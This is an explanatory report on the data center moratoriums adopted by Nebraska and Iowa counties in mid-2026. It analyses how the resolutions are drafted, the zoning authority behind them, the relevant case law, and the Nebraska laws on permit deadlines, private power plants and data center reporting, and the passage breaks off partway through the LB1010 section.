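# County data center moratoriums in Nebraska and Iowa in mid-2026

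## What had happened by July 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

A county data center moratorium is a temporary stop, with set dates, on accepting, processing or approving applications to build data centers. Data centers are buildings or campuses of computer servers that store and process data, including for AI. In the first days of July 2026, eleven of Nebraska's 93 counties had a moratorium. Three counties in northwest Iowa (Woodbury, Plymouth and Sioux) had adopted theirs in June. South Dakota, which borders both states, had no statewide pause because its Legislature had rejected one earlier in the year. But a South Dakota law that took effect on July 1 makes data centers pay for the electricity costs they cause and protects local governments' power to regulate them.

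The Nebraska figure comes from *Data centers are eyeing Nebraska. Here’s how counties are responding* (2026), which Nebraska Public Media, the state's public broadcaster, published on July 2 after asking all 93 counties about their current and future rules. A day later, *Growing number of county moratoriums on data centers in Nebraska, Iowa* (Hayworth, 2026) combined that survey with news of the June votes in Iowa and the new South Dakota law. Hayworth reports for Siouxland Public Media, which serves the area around Sioux City, where the three states meet. Nearly all of the second report's Nebraska material repeats the first, so both reports rest on the same count. Hayworth adds that Tenaska, whose representative spoke against a moratorium in Gage County, is helping to build Google's data center in north Lincoln. Nebraska Public Media described Tenaska only as an energy company based in Omaha.

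The count of eleven was provisional. Nebraska Public Media gave some of its other totals for "those that responded", which suggests that some counties did not respond, so the survey could have missed a moratorium. Gage and Garfield counties were partway through adopting their own, and four more counties were considering moratoriums as placeholders until they could draft rules specific to data centers.

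Most such votes can fairly be called placeholders. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found that local officials across the country had mostly designed their moratoriums as pauses while they wrote development standards, not as outright bans. Most last six to 12 months, according to *Moratorium Nation*, an online inventory that runs to April 2026. Those in Nebraska and Iowa usually last six months to two years.

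### What a data center is, and why developers want farmland

*Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott 2026), a brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government in New York, defines data centers as large facilities that hold the infrastructure for running computers and networks, including servers and data storage systems. A large center may also need backup generators, substations, battery storage, cooling equipment and water, according to a draft Memphis law summarized in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood 2026). DW reported in July 2026 that the United States had about 4,600 data centers, which together used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity, and more than 1,500 further sites under construction.

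A hyperscale data center is a very large one. *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a Local Progress guide for local officials who want to stop or slow construction, describes these centers as holding thousands of servers and often covering more than a million square feet. People who write rules usually measure a center by the electric power it draws, in megawatts (MW), rather than by floor area. A common threshold for "hyperscale" is 100 MW. A campus drawing that much day and night uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. An average American household uses a little under 11 megawatt-hours a year, so the same power would supply roughly 80,000 households.

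There is no single legal definition, and governments set very different thresholds. Most of the thresholds below come from the North Dakota Legislative Council's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), a July memorandum for that state's legislators. S&P Global reported the Maryland figure, and Nebraska Public Media reported the Nebraska one.

| Place and measure | Threshold | Consequence for larger facilities |
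|---|---|---|
| South Dakota, Senate Bill 135 | 10 MW | Separate electric service terms; the center reimburses the costs of serving it |
| New York, bills the Legislature passed in June | 20 MW | One-year stop on state permits |
| Montgomery County, Maryland | 25 MW | 18-month local moratorium |
| New York, governor's order of July | 50 MW | State moratorium of up to one year |
| Oklahoma, House Bill 2992 | 75 MW | Separate electricity tariffs and contracts of at least ten years |
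| Alabama, Senate Bill 270 | 150 MW | State review of the center's power contract |
| Nebraska, LB1261 | 1,000 MW | Permission for a private company to generate power on site |

A county board that wants to pause only large projects has to set its own size threshold. A 60 MW center could count as large in one state but not in another.

Developers are looking at farmland largely because of the size of the new campuses. Metropolitan areas have hosted data centers for cloud services for many years, but *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) explains that the campuses now being built for AI need much more land, energy and water than those of the 2000s and 2010s. Developers plan to put two-thirds of all new facilities in rural communities. The Rockefeller Institute of Government described one proposal near Syracuse, New York, for a 120-acre campus with an expected capacity of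 300 MW. A parcel of that size is easier to assemble in a farming county than in a city.

Besides open land, a data center campus needs a connection to the high-voltage transmission network, because the lines that serve houses and small businesses cannot carry hundreds of megawatts. If the land is beside a transmission line or a large substation, the utility has less new line to build across other people's property. A corn or soybean field there can be a much better site than an otherwise similar field 20 miles away.

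A Harvard researcher wrote in Fortune (2026) that technology companies build capacity before customers ask for it, and that the growth of AI had produced more than 1,000 pending data center proposals nationwide by June. Many will probably never be built. A land option is a paid right, but not a duty, to buy a property later on agreed terms. A developer can hold options on several sites at once and then build on one or none. Interest in a county's land may therefore be real and well advanced before anyone files an application.

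### Who decides on rural land

Zoning is the set of local rules on what an owner may build where. A city or village writes the rules for land inside its limits, and the county generally writes them for unincorporated land, which is land outside any city or village. The National Association of Counties notes in *The "Backslash Backlash"* (2026) that any data center in the United States has to be located in a county.

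The county board decides whether to adopt a moratorium. Its elected members are called commissioners in some counties and supervisors in others, and news reports sometimes use different names for the same board. Hayworth wrote that the Gage County proposal would go to the "county commission", while Nebraska Public Media called that body the Board of Supervisors. A separate, appointed planning commission, called the zoning commission in some Iowa counties, holds hearings on land use and makes recommendations to the board. Gage County's planning commission voted in mid-June, after a four-hour meeting, to recommend an 18-month moratorium, which could not take effect until the board acted.

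Two documents guide both bodies. The comprehensive plan describes how the county expects to use its land over the long term, such as which areas should stay in farming and where industry or housing might go. The zoning regulations, which are based on that plan, divide the county into districts and list which uses an owner may start in each district without asking and which need case-by-case permission. That permission is called a conditional use permit or, in many counties, a special use permit, and data center developers typically seek one, according to Nebraska Public Media. The developer files an application, the planning commission holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, and the board then grants the permit, refuses it, or grants it with conditions, such as a noise limit or a minimum distance from the nearest house.

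This works tolerably well for uses that the regulations anticipated. Many county codes, however, do not mention data centers, so officials have to decide which existing category a project belongs to. The developer's description may not help them. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) points to advice from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, which warns local officials to watch for vague terms such as "light industrial". In Sangamon County, Illinois, the board approved a $500 million data center in April under a zoning code that was not written for that type of development. Lori McKiernan of the nonprofit Sustainable Springfield thinks developers seek out such places, as Bottar reported in *As people protest data centers across the Heartland, lawmakers rush to regulate*, though cheap land near a power line would draw them to the same counties. Whatever the developers'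 motives, a moratorium gives a county time to close the gap in its code before an application arrives.

A county's authority also has geographic limits. A city can annex adjoining land and bring it under city zoning, and the county's rules, including any moratorium, then generally no longer apply there. Some counties hardly use their authority. Ten in Nebraska have neither a zoning department nor a planning commission, and any regulation there is up to the cities and villages.

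A county's rules also don't apply in neighboring counties. Kate Stoll of the American Association for the Advancement of Science told Bottar about county commissioners who tried to slow a proposal while they put safeguards in place. The developers signed a deal with the neighboring county instead, and the first county "got the externalities without the benefits", meaning the side effects without the tax revenue. Jonathan Coppess, who directs an agricultural policy program at the University of Illinois, said, "This isn't fair to put on a county board." He argued for federal regulation because water and electricity cross state lines too. In July 2026 no such regulation was in prospect, so the decision remained with county boards.

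### The national setting

State governments had spent years trying to attract data centers. In May 2026, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 38 states with tax incentives for them (NCSL 2026). Iowa is among the 38, but Nebraska and South Dakota are not. The count covers only incentives made specifically for data centers, so it leaves out Nebraska's main business incentive program, which served many industries and was open to data centers until the governor blocked them from using it, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. The most common incentive is a sales tax exemption for servers and other equipment; 14 states also exempt the electricity that qualifying centers use, and 11 offer partial property tax relief, as the North Dakota Legislative Council reported. Lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict data center subsidies.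 Eight states passed such bills, and only Maine repealed all of its subsidies.

Statewide moratoriums were harder to enact. Legislators in 15 states introduced moratorium bills during the 2025–26 sessions. By July the proposals had failed in Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wisconsin, and Maine's governor had vetoed another, partly out of concern for a project meant to help a community that had lost its mill. New York's Legislature passed a one-year moratorium on June 4. Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a separate one by executive order on July 14, the first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers in the country. No state moratorium was in force when the Nebraska and Iowa counties voted in June.

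Local governments moved much faster, though the number that acted depends heavily on the source. A Bipartisan Policy Center report of July 29, cited by S&P Global, identified 54 local moratoriums. For August, Tilton used a list of nearly 700 local measures, 84 percent of them already enacted, but that list includes zoning updates and permanent bans as well as pauses. A single tracker gives a more reliable measure of growth. The dashboard of Interconnected, an investor's newsletter, showed 55 active moratoriums in April and 183 by some time after New York's order. *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026), a Scripps News report of October 7, gives the latest national total, which covers towns, cities and counties with either a moratorium or a ban. Only a quarter of the measures on Tilton's list were in rural areas, so the thinly populated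 Nebraska counties that acted by July were not typical of the movement.

These totals are a poor guide to how much construction has stopped. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed each project and expected delays to about 2.3 of the roughly 21 gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 MW) planned in areas with local moratoriums, according to Tom's Hardware's October article *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most of the moratoriums did not cover the project's site, took effect after the project had its permit, or would end before the developer needed one.

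Public opinion has been clearer. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans did not want a data center built near them. By November 4, the day after the midterm elections, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers, and Greenwood reported that they chose tighter control in 46. *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, covered 34 winning candidates for governor, 12 of whom supported bans or moratoriums. Iowa was one of the states where a Democrat won the governorship after long Republican control.

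## How a county moratorium works

The document that creates a moratorium is usually short. Resolution 14,064 of Woodbury County, Iowa, is a useful example because it is plainly worded and another county has since repeated most of it. The county's five supervisors adopted it unanimously on June 23, 2026, after a possible data center site in the town of Salix had drawn local opposition.

### What Woodbury County's resolution provides

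The Woodbury County Board of Supervisors' *Twelve (12) month Moratorium on the acceptance, processing, and approval of applications* begins with eight findings. The most specific is that the table of land uses in the county's zoning ordinance has no category for modern data centers. The board also found that data centers may use a great deal of water and electricity and make continuous noise, and that approving new ones while the county reviews the ordinance could defeat the purpose of the review. None of the findings mentions Salix or any company, which could matter if a developer sued.

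The first clause prohibits the "acceptance, processing, consideration, or approval" of applications for any type or class of data center. Because staff cannot accept an application, it never becomes pending. Under a ban on approvals alone, a developer could still file an application and wait. Filing can strengthen a developer's position in court, and in Nebraska it also sets a deadline for the county's decision. A county official told the commissioners of Lincoln County (2026) that they now had 180 days to reach a final decision on a conditional use permit.

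The clause covers zoning, subdivision, site plan, conditional use, building permit and rezoning applications, as well as "other development applications." A developer therefore cannot use the year to get farmland rezoned or divided into lots before applying for a building permit. The resolution does not stop anyone from buying land, signing an option or negotiating with a utility, since none of those steps requires an application to the county.

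The definition of "data center" covers any facility used primarily for the centralized storage, management, processing or transmission of digital data, and any whose principal use involves high-density servers or specialized cooling. It sets no minimum size in megawatts or square feet, so it covers a small standalone server building as well as a hyperscale campus. It probably does not cover a hospital's server room, because the building's principal use is medical.

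The resolution exempts data centers already operating lawfully, applications that had received "all required final approvals" before June 23, and routine maintenance or upgrades that do not amount to an expansion. It has no procedure for a developer who claims special hardship.

The moratorium runs for 12 months from adoption. The supervisors can rescind it earlier or extend it by passing another resolution, with no limit on the number or length of extensions. New rules would not end it automatically. If the county finished its ordinance in March 2027, for example, the supervisors would still have to lift the moratorium before anyone could apply. Staff must review the zoning provisions, propose definitions and standards, and consult the county attorney, but they have no deadline.

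### How the designs differ

On July 31, the Iowa County Board of Supervisors (2026) passed a resolution that repeats Woodbury's almost word for word, including the definition, the exemptions and the 12-month term. The few changes mostly remove references to zoning. The board did not mention a zoning ordinance in its findings or the planning and zoning commission in its instructions to staff. These edits would suit a county with little or no zoning, although "rezoning" is still on the list of barred applications. Another edit makes less sense because it requires staff to review "any data center request to build" in the county during a year in which they may not accept or consider one.

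Moratoriums in other counties differ in scope and length. The details below come from the Woodbury text, KLEM's *Plymouth County supervisors approve one-year data center moratorium* (2026), the Adams County Board of Supervisors' *Board Minutes June 15, 2026* (2026), Nebraska Public Media's *Twelfth Nebraska county temporarily bans data centers* (2026) and, for Cherry County, Wonnenberg's *How to prevent a data center?* (2026). The last column gives expiry dates calculated from the day of the vote, except for Plymouth's, which KLEM reported.

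| County | Vote in 2026 | Scope | Length | Expiry, unless the board changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodbury, Iowa | June 23 | All data centers | 12 months | June 23, 2027 |
| Plymouth, Iowa | June 16 | Large-scale data centers and industrial battery storage; the board can revoke or extend at any time | 12 months | June 16, 2027 |
| Adams, Iowa | June 15 | All data centers, including site work | 24 months | June 15, 2028 |
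| Logan, Nebraska | July 15 | Data centers, wind, solar and cryptocurrency mining | 12 months | July 15, 2027 |
| Cherry, Nebraska | July 14 | Conditional use permits generally | 6 months | January 14, 2027 |

Cherry County's moratorium does not depend on a definition of a data center. The Cherry County Board of Commissioners' *Agenda* (2026) lists it only as a "Conditional Use Permit (CUP) Moratorium". A developer cannot avoid such a pause by describing the project as something else, but it also delays unrelated projects that need the same kind of permit, which may be one reason the board limited it to six months. Also in Nebraska, Banner County's *Suggested Moratorium Resolution 26* (2026), put forward in March, goes further. It would pause nearly all commercial and industrial development for a year, with exceptions for farming, livestock, the military and existing utilities.

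Boards that want a narrower pause have to define which facilities it covers. As drafted, Loup County, Nebraska's *Resolution No. 2026-25* (2026) applies to data centers and cryptocurrency mines that can draw 65 kilowatts or more. That is roughly the average demand of 50 households, so the threshold excludes very little. Lancaster County considered a test based on income instead. Its proposed moratorium, as 105.3 The Bone described it, defined a data center as a facility that gets most of its income from compiling, storing and maintaining digital information. This would exclude ordinary offices, but a company that builds servers for its own use might argue that it is exempt because its income comes from advertising or retail. *Lancaster County Data Center Task Force Replaces Proposed Moratorium* (Adcox, 2026) reports that the county chose a task force over a moratorium in September, so it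 never had to test the wording.

Adams County's resolution stops county staff from handling applications and, unlike Woodbury's, also forbids anyone to begin grading, excavation or construction for a data center. This ban changes little where every large building needs a county permit, but where the county requires no permit, only a direct ban on the work would hold a project back, because the developer has no need to apply.

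### Where the power comes from, and its limits

The Woodbury board relied on chapter 331 of the Iowa Code, which sets out the general powers of counties, and chapter 335, which covers zoning. The Iowa Legislature's *Chapter 335 County Zoning* lets a board of supervisors regulate the location and use of buildings and land by ordinance, in accordance with a comprehensive plan, for purposes that include protecting health and the general welfare. The main zoning sections do not mention moratoriums, so they neither expressly authorize one nor limit its length.

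Section 335.3 of the same chapter stops county zoning at city limits. Woodbury's resolution repeats this rule, and Siouxland Public Media (2026) reported at the time that no county moratorium could halt a project inside Salix. The Adams resolution refers more loosely to controlling data centers "within the County and surrounding areas". The county has no zoning power over its neighbors, and the Adams County Board of Supervisors' *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) had correctly described the moratorium as applying to unincorporated areas.

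Chapter 335 does not settle whether a county can adopt a moratorium by resolution. A zoning regulation in Iowa has to be an ordinance, and it cannot take effect until the board has published notice and held a public hearing. Woodbury, Plymouth, Adams and Iowa counties all acted by resolution, a simpler kind of vote, though Adams also gave notice and held a hearing. The Woodbury County Board of Supervisors' *Minutes* (2026) list seven people who raised concerns before the vote, but no motion to open a formal hearing. A developer could argue that a year-long stop on permits is in effect a zoning regulation and is void without the required steps. The county could answer that it has only paused its own paperwork while it prepares an ordinance, which will go through the full procedure. Taylor County reduced this risk by adopting a ten-page ordinance on July 30, which KXCV's *Taylor County IA board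 of supervisors approves a moratorium on data centers* (2026) describes.

Case law gives the counties some general support. *Land Use Moratoria*, a chapter in a legal reference work, reports that a number of state courts have held that the power to zone, or a local government's home rule power, includes the power to impose a moratorium. Woodbury's finding that moratoriums are "a recognized and lawful planning tool" adds little, because a board cannot make its action lawful by declaring it so.

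Section 23-114 of Nebraska's statutes lets a county board create a planning commission, adopt a comprehensive plan and adopt a zoning resolution with the force of law (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Zoning regulations; when authorized; powers; manufactured homes; limitation of jurisdiction*, 2026). Under section 23-114.03, also published by Counsel Stack, a board can adopt or amend zoning regulations only after it has adopted the plan and received the planning commission's specific recommendations.

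The Nebraska Supreme Court enforced the first of those requirements in 2000, in a dispute over a large hog facility. According to LexPlug's summary of *Enterprise Partners v. County of Perkins*, any county regulation that legally controls the use of property is a zoning regulation, whatever the county calls it, and is invalid if the county had no comprehensive plan when it acted. A moratorium on land use permits seems to fit that description, which may be why the Banner County text opens by stating that the county has a plan. The rule also casts doubt on a view the Cherry County Planning Commission (2025) recorded, that the county board could impose a moratorium on livestock feeding operations without the commission's recommendation.

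Nebraska once let some counties adopt temporary zoning, after notice and a hearing, while they prepared or implemented a plan, according to Justia's *Temporary zoning regulations; procedure* (2009). Justia's *Temporary zoning regulations; requirements* (2009) shows that the Legislature did not let them use it for a moratorium on livestock waste facilities. All such temporary rules expired in 2001, so county boards now have to rely on their ordinary zoning powers. The Loup County draft cites section 19-901, the zoning statute for cities and villages, rather than those powers. It also refers to the county's "corporate limits", so someone probably adapted it from a city's ordinance.

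The U.S. Constitution sets no fixed maximum length either. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe argued that a 32-month halt to development had taken their property and entitled them to compensation. The Supreme Court refused to treat every delay of more than a year as unconstitutional, though it suggested that such delays might deserve special skepticism. Courts weigh the owner's reasonable expectations against the time that sensible planning needs. Adams County's 24-month moratorium is within the range the Court has tolerated, but the county would need to show that it was using the time to plan.

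### Projects already under way

A developer may have spent years and millions of dollars on a site before the county votes. In Iowa, that spending now gives the developer very little protection. The leading case is *Worthwhile Wind LLC vs. Worth County Board of Supervisors*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided on April 24, 2026, two months before the Woodbury vote.

The company had been planning up to 55 wind turbines in Worth County since 2018. It had signed easements with more than 100 landowners, paid for environmental studies, posted about $3.8 million in deposits for a grid connection and spent another $2.8 million by its own count. It had never applied for a permit to build the turbines, but the county did not require one in most of the project area. In April 2021 the supervisors adopted a moratorium. In June 2022 they passed an ordinance on noise, height and setbacks, which the company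 calculated would remove 98.2 percent of its buildable land. A trial court ruled that the company could finish the project under the old law.

The Supreme Court reversed, with one justice dissenting. In Iowa, the law in force on the day of the decision generally governs a project. One exception is for vested rights, which the majority held a developer acquires only by relying on a permit or other official approval. The other is for bad faith, which requires both an illegal act and an improper purpose, such as adopting a rule designed to frustrate one applicant. The majority conceded that the reference to "a wind energy company" in Worth County's moratorium was suggestive, but it found no bad faith in the later ordinance, partly because the county had negotiated with the company for a year in between. The majority reasoned that adopting a moratorium on learning of a large project was consistent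 with a legitimate interest in having adequate rules first.

Justice McDermott dissented, arguing that the company could not have obtained a permit that did not exist and citing earlier cases in which owners without building permits had won. The objection is serious for unzoned land but weaker in a county such as Woodbury, where a data center developer could have applied for a permit before the board acted. For these developers, the ruling means that land options, engineering studies and utility deposits do not secure the right to build under the old rules.

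The law is less clear for applications already on file. Woodbury's resolution exempts only those with every final approval, so it would have halted any application still under review on June 23. Filing alone does not create a vested right in Iowa, though it does in some states. But the majority in *Worthwhile Wind* stressed that Worth County had no pending application to delay, and it described officials who stall a conforming application while they change the rules as the typical case of bad faith. An applicant whose project was under review would therefore have a better claim than the wind company did.

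The Loup County draft avoids that dispute by letting any application that was complete and accepted before the moratorium took effect go ahead under the old rules. Later applicants could ask for relief if they proved, among other things, that they faced a unique hardship they had not caused and that their project would not harm the electric system. Adams County's provision for exceptions is a single sentence that lets developers submit individual applications to the supervisors. It sets no standard for judging them, so the board could find it difficult to explain why it accepted one project and refused another.

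### From the first proposal to expiry

In Cass County, Nebraska, the process took about a month from recommendation to vote. The planning commission voted 7–1 to recommend a moratorium and sent it to the board of commissioners, according to Cass County's *July 13 2026 Minutes* (2026). The commission also recommended draft data center regulations that evening, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Cass County moves closer to moratorium on data centers*. The board approved a 12-month pause 5–0 on August 11 (Adams, 2026, *Cass County Board of Commissioners unanimously vote for data center moratorium*).

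A developer can use a month's warning to file an application before the vote. Iowa boards have often moved faster. Plymouth County's supervisors discussed a moratorium with their planning and zoning commission one week and voted the next. Adams County opened its hearing at 9:23 a.m., closed it at 9:31 and had passed the resolution by 9:45.

Writing the permanent rules takes much longer. On June 23, Woodbury's supervisors passed a separate motion asking the county's zoning commission to review permits for industrial data centers and recommend changes, with public input sessions. Iowa Public Radio's *Woodbury County approves 1-year moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that the sessions would begin that summer. The commission's draft must then go back to the supervisors, who must hold their own hearing before adopting it.

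A six-month moratorium allows about six meetings if the planning commission meets monthly, and other zoning work can take up much of that time. The notice from Cherry County (2026) lists data center regulations on the planning commission's August 11 agenda. The commission was also revising much of the zoning code. On September 1 it spent an hour and three-quarters mostly on livestock and solar rules, postponed the solar rules and set its next meeting for October 6. The minutes of the Cherry County Planning Commission (2026) record no discussion of data centers that day.

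If a moratorium expires before the new rules are ready, the old rules apply again and staff must start accepting applications. Worth County adopted its wind ordinance four days before its moratorium was due to end. Other boards have extended their moratoriums. The supervisors of Palo Alto County, Iowa, knew of companies that wanted to build when they extended a pause on cryptocurrency and data mining facilities in March 2026. The extension lasts until April 1, 2027, or until an ordinance passes, according to More 104.9's *Palo Alto County Supervisors Extend Moratorium on Data Mining Center Development* (2026).

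Repeated extensions would begin to resemble a permanent ban, and it is not clear whether a Nebraska county could adopt one outright. When Cherry County's planning commission discussed the question in 2025, one member reported that a federal judge had advised Knox County that it could ban wind and solar projects. Another member cited an attorney general's report that a county may restrict a legal business through setbacks and height limits but cannot prohibit it.

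## Nebraska's state rules on permits, private power plants and data centers

Legislative Bill 663 (LB663), which the Nebraska Legislature passed in February 2026, gives counties a fixed number of days to decide on a conditional use permit. This deadline made it riskier for a county to have no rules in place, as can happen when a moratorium expires before new rules are ready. On April 10, the Legislature passed two more bills. LB1261 protects certain private power plants that serve very large customers, and LB1010 requires data centers to report their size and their use of power and water. On July 20, Governor Jim Pillen cut off a tax incentive by executive order. None of these measures requires or forbids a moratorium.

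### The permit deadline in LB663

The text of LB663 covers more than livestock siting, although the bill grew out of concerns about livestock farming and the Nebraska Legislature's official news report, *Conditional use permit measure clears final round*, presents it as a livestock siting bill. The Legislature's *Legislative Bill 663* (2026) amends the general statute on county conditional use permits and special exceptions, and its deadlines do not mention livestock. The Omaha law firm Baird Holm pointed out that other parts of the same statute apply expressly to livestock operations, so legislators knew how to write such a limit. The firm represents developers, who benefit from the broad reading. But according to its *Nebraska Statute Streamlining County Conditional Use Permits Takes Effect* (2026), the Nebraska Association of County Officials, whose members have to meet the deadlines,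 has publicly confirmed that reading.

The law took effect on July 18, 2026, according to that August bulletin. The firm's April bulletin, *Nebraska Legislature Streamlines County Conditional Use Permitting* (Baird Holm, 2026), gave an expected date of July 17.

The clock starts when the planning commission receives an application. Where the county board has the final say, the application goes through two rounds.

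| Step | Time allowed | Stated consequence of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| Commission or zoning administrator checks whether the application is complete | 30 days from receipt | None |
| County tells the applicant in writing what is missing | 10 days after finding the application incomplete | None |
| Commission or administrator checks again | 30 days after the applicant sends more information | None |
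| Commission decides, or makes its recommendation to the board | 90 days after it receives a complete application | None |
| Board makes its own check for completeness | 30 days from the recommendation, with the same 10-day and 30-day steps if anything is missing | None |
| Board grants or denies the permit | 90 days after it receives a complete application | The permit is "deemed granted" |

The 180 days an official quoted to Lincoln County's commissioners is the sum of the two 90-day periods. That total is right if the application is complete when the developer files it and the completeness checks take place within each 90-day period. If each period begins only after a 30-day check, the total is 240 days. The text allows both readings, particularly for the board, whose 90 days run from "receiving a complete application as determined by the board", so a cautious county would plan for 180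 days.

A permit is approved automatically only if the board misses its deadline. When the commission makes the final decision, the bill sets the same 90-day deadline, but the permit is not automatically approved if the commission misses it.

If a board learns something that "materially affects" an application, it can gain time by requiring a new application or scheduling a hearing at least 90 days away. It has another 90 days to decide after that. As written, the board has to act before the 90-day period in the subdivision on the planning commission ends, but that period may already be over when the commission's recommendation arrives. The drafters probably meant the board's own 90 days.

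LB663 also narrows the grounds for refusal. Officials must base their decision solely on the county's zoning regulations, and must presume that the applicant will obey local, state and federal law. Without factual evidence against an application, they have to approve it. They cannot require the developer to obtain, for example, a state water permit first. These rules favor applicants, especially in counties with no noise limit or setback for data centers, where the board has few standards on which to base a refusal. Anyone who appeals a decision needs clear and convincing evidence that it was arbitrary, capricious or illegal, or that it departed from the zoning regulations, which protects a well-documented refusal as much as an approval.

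The county officials' association warned that the bill would affect county finances, in its estimate for the Nebraska Legislature's *LB 663 Fiscal Note* (2026). The new duties include two hours of training per term for county attorneys, planning commissioners and board members in counties with zoning.

### The same application with and without a moratorium

Suppose a developer files a complete application for a data center on September 1, 2026, in a county that has no moratorium and whose zoning regulations don't mention data centers. The board makes the final decision.

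The county must first decide whether it can grant the permit. The statute allows conditional use permits only for uses "specifically identified" in the county's regulations. If no listed use fits, the county can refuse, and officials in Clay and Cuming counties told Nebraska Public Media that they would deny any data center application. The developer would then have to ask for a change to the regulations, and LB663 sets no deadline for that.

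If the county decides instead that the project fits an existing category, such as light industry, the commission has until November 30 to make its recommendation. The board then has until February 28, 2027, to decide, or until April 29 if both bodies take an extra 30 days to check for completeness. A county that starts writing data center rules in September could easily still be writing them in February. If the board misses its deadline, the developer gets the permit, probably without conditions, because the board will not have set any.

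The county would take a risk by ignoring the application, even if data centers fit no listed use. The developer could claim a permit by default, and the county would answer that the statute allows no permit for an unlisted use. LB663 does not settle which provision prevails. The county would avoid this dispute by issuing a written denial with the findings of fact that the bill requires.

Now suppose the board had adopted a 12-month moratorium on August 3 that stops staff from accepting applications. Staff turn away the developer's application on September 1. The clock does not start, because the planning commission has received nothing. The developer has to wait until August 2027 and then apply under whatever rules the county has by then.

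This protection is inferred, since LB663 does not mention moratoriums. A developer could deliver the documents anyway and argue that the commission has received them and that a county cannot suspend a state deadline by resolution. If a moratorium covered only approvals, the deadline would still apply, and the board would have to deny the permit in time or the permit would be granted by default. The denial would also have to be based on the zoning regulations, which gives a county another reason to adopt its moratorium through the full zoning procedure.

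Jon Cannon, who heads the county officials' association, predicted that the deadline would lead to more moratoriums, though the bill's supporters had wanted to stop counties from needlessly delaying projects. He expected a number of counties to decide they needed to get their regulations in order first, and said "they may put moratoriums on a lot of things, not just data centers", according to Flatwater Free Press' *A Nebraska county just banned new data centers*.

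Cherry County and Logan County both voted in the last week before the law took effect, and their votes closely fit that prediction because neither moratorium was limited to data centers. The timing does not prove that LB663 caused the votes, because counties were reacting to several things at once. Residents at the Gage County hearing, for example, worried that LB663 and LB1261 together were rushing the process.

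To help counties write rules, the association had also started a working group by early July to develop a toolkit on land use permits, Nebraska Public Media reported.

### Private power plants under LB1261

Publicly owned utilities supply Nebraska's electricity. A public power district can use eminent domain to take any private property used to generate or deliver electricity, as long as it compensates the owner. State law already exempted private wind, solar and other renewable plants that met certain conditions. Private gas plants had no such exemption, so a company that built one beside its data center risked losing the plant to a public utility.

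The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1261* (2026) removes that risk only if the plant serves an industrial customer whose new electric load at a single site exceeds 1,000 MW, enough to supply roughly 800,000 households. A 300 MW campus, large by most standards, would not qualify. The bill does not name data centers, but State Senator Mike Jacobson, who sits on the Natural Resources Committee, considers large ones the most likely to reach the threshold. He wrote that some heavy manufacturers also approach or exceed it.

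The plant must be on or next to the customer's site and connect to the grid at an electrically equivalent point. Like other new power plants, it also needs approval from the Nebraska Power Review Board. Its owner must sign a long-term contract with the local public utility and, if they are separate bodies, with the utility's wholesale supplier and the owner of the transmission lines. The contract must preserve the utility's exclusive right to serve retail customers, bar the industrial customer from reselling electricity, and waive eminent domain for the length of the contract. The utility's governing body must approve the contract.

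The industrial customer must pay every cost and fee that its project causes for any publicly owned or cooperative utility in Nebraska, including grid upgrades and congestion fees (charges for using crowded transmission lines). The exception covers contracts signed by December 31, 2031, even if the plant opens later.

LB1261 protects companies that choose to build a power plant, but a data center may still buy all its power from a public utility. The plant may serve only its industrial customer unless the utility's governing body agrees to waive that restriction. In an August column, *Data Center Development & Protecting Nebraska Resources*, Pillen (2026) overstated the law when he wrote that it "requires that entities create their own electricity" and lets them sell the excess back to the grid.

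### The arguments over LB1261

Senator Barry DeKay sponsored LB1261 at Pillen's request. In arguing for it, he said public power currently puts up much of the capital needed to serve large new customers. "The question is, who is going to shoulder the burden?" he asked, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska energy law touted by Gov. Pillen, state leaders as development boost*. Under the bill, a private company invests in the new power plants instead, and existing customers do not pay for generation they cannot use. DeKay's one condition for carrying the bill was that the public power districts be comfortable with it, and their lawyers helped draft it. The Omaha and Lincoln utilities both supported it at the committee hearing, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1261* (2026).

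Senator Mike Moser of Columbus told the Nebraska Legislature that if a private project collapsed, utilities and their customers would not bear the losses on the unused plant.

Senator Danielle Conrad of Lincoln voted against the bill in committee, which advanced it 6–2, and then filibustered it for hours on the floor. She argued that legislators were rushing to create a new business model for one large company. "There's little, if any, environmental protection, and there's a significant lack of transparency," Conrad told Nebraska Public Media. She also objected to tax breaks and the absence of labor standards. Senator John Cavanaugh of Omaha thought the bill endangered public power for one project that might never arrive. Tenaska, the energy company that had been optioning land in southeast Nebraska, gave input on the bill, and its chief executive testified in favor.

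Conrad and her allies offered almost a dozen amendments. One would have required data centers to use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water instead of constantly drawing more. Others would have made a company seeking a connection disclose how much power and water it would use, where both would come from, and how that use might affect the state's economy, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Legislature advances bill paving the way for data centers*. Another called for renewable energy and battery storage to the extent feasible. Amendment AM2123 would have denied state tax incentives to the private power plants. Senators rejected the amendments and passed the bill 33–16.

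The two sides largely argued about different things. DeKay could point to a clause that makes the customer pay, although this doesn't establish how well such clauses protect other customers. Conrad was right that the bill contains no conditions on water use or emissions. A county that wants them has to write them into its zoning regulations or rely on other state permits.

### Annual reports and large-load rules under LB1010

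LB1010, which passed 49–0 on the same day, enacted part of what Conrad wanted on disclosure. Most of the bill concerns battery storage. Its data center provisions came from a separate proposal by Senator Machaela Cavanaugh of Omaha, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Battery storage framework, large load regulations approved*.

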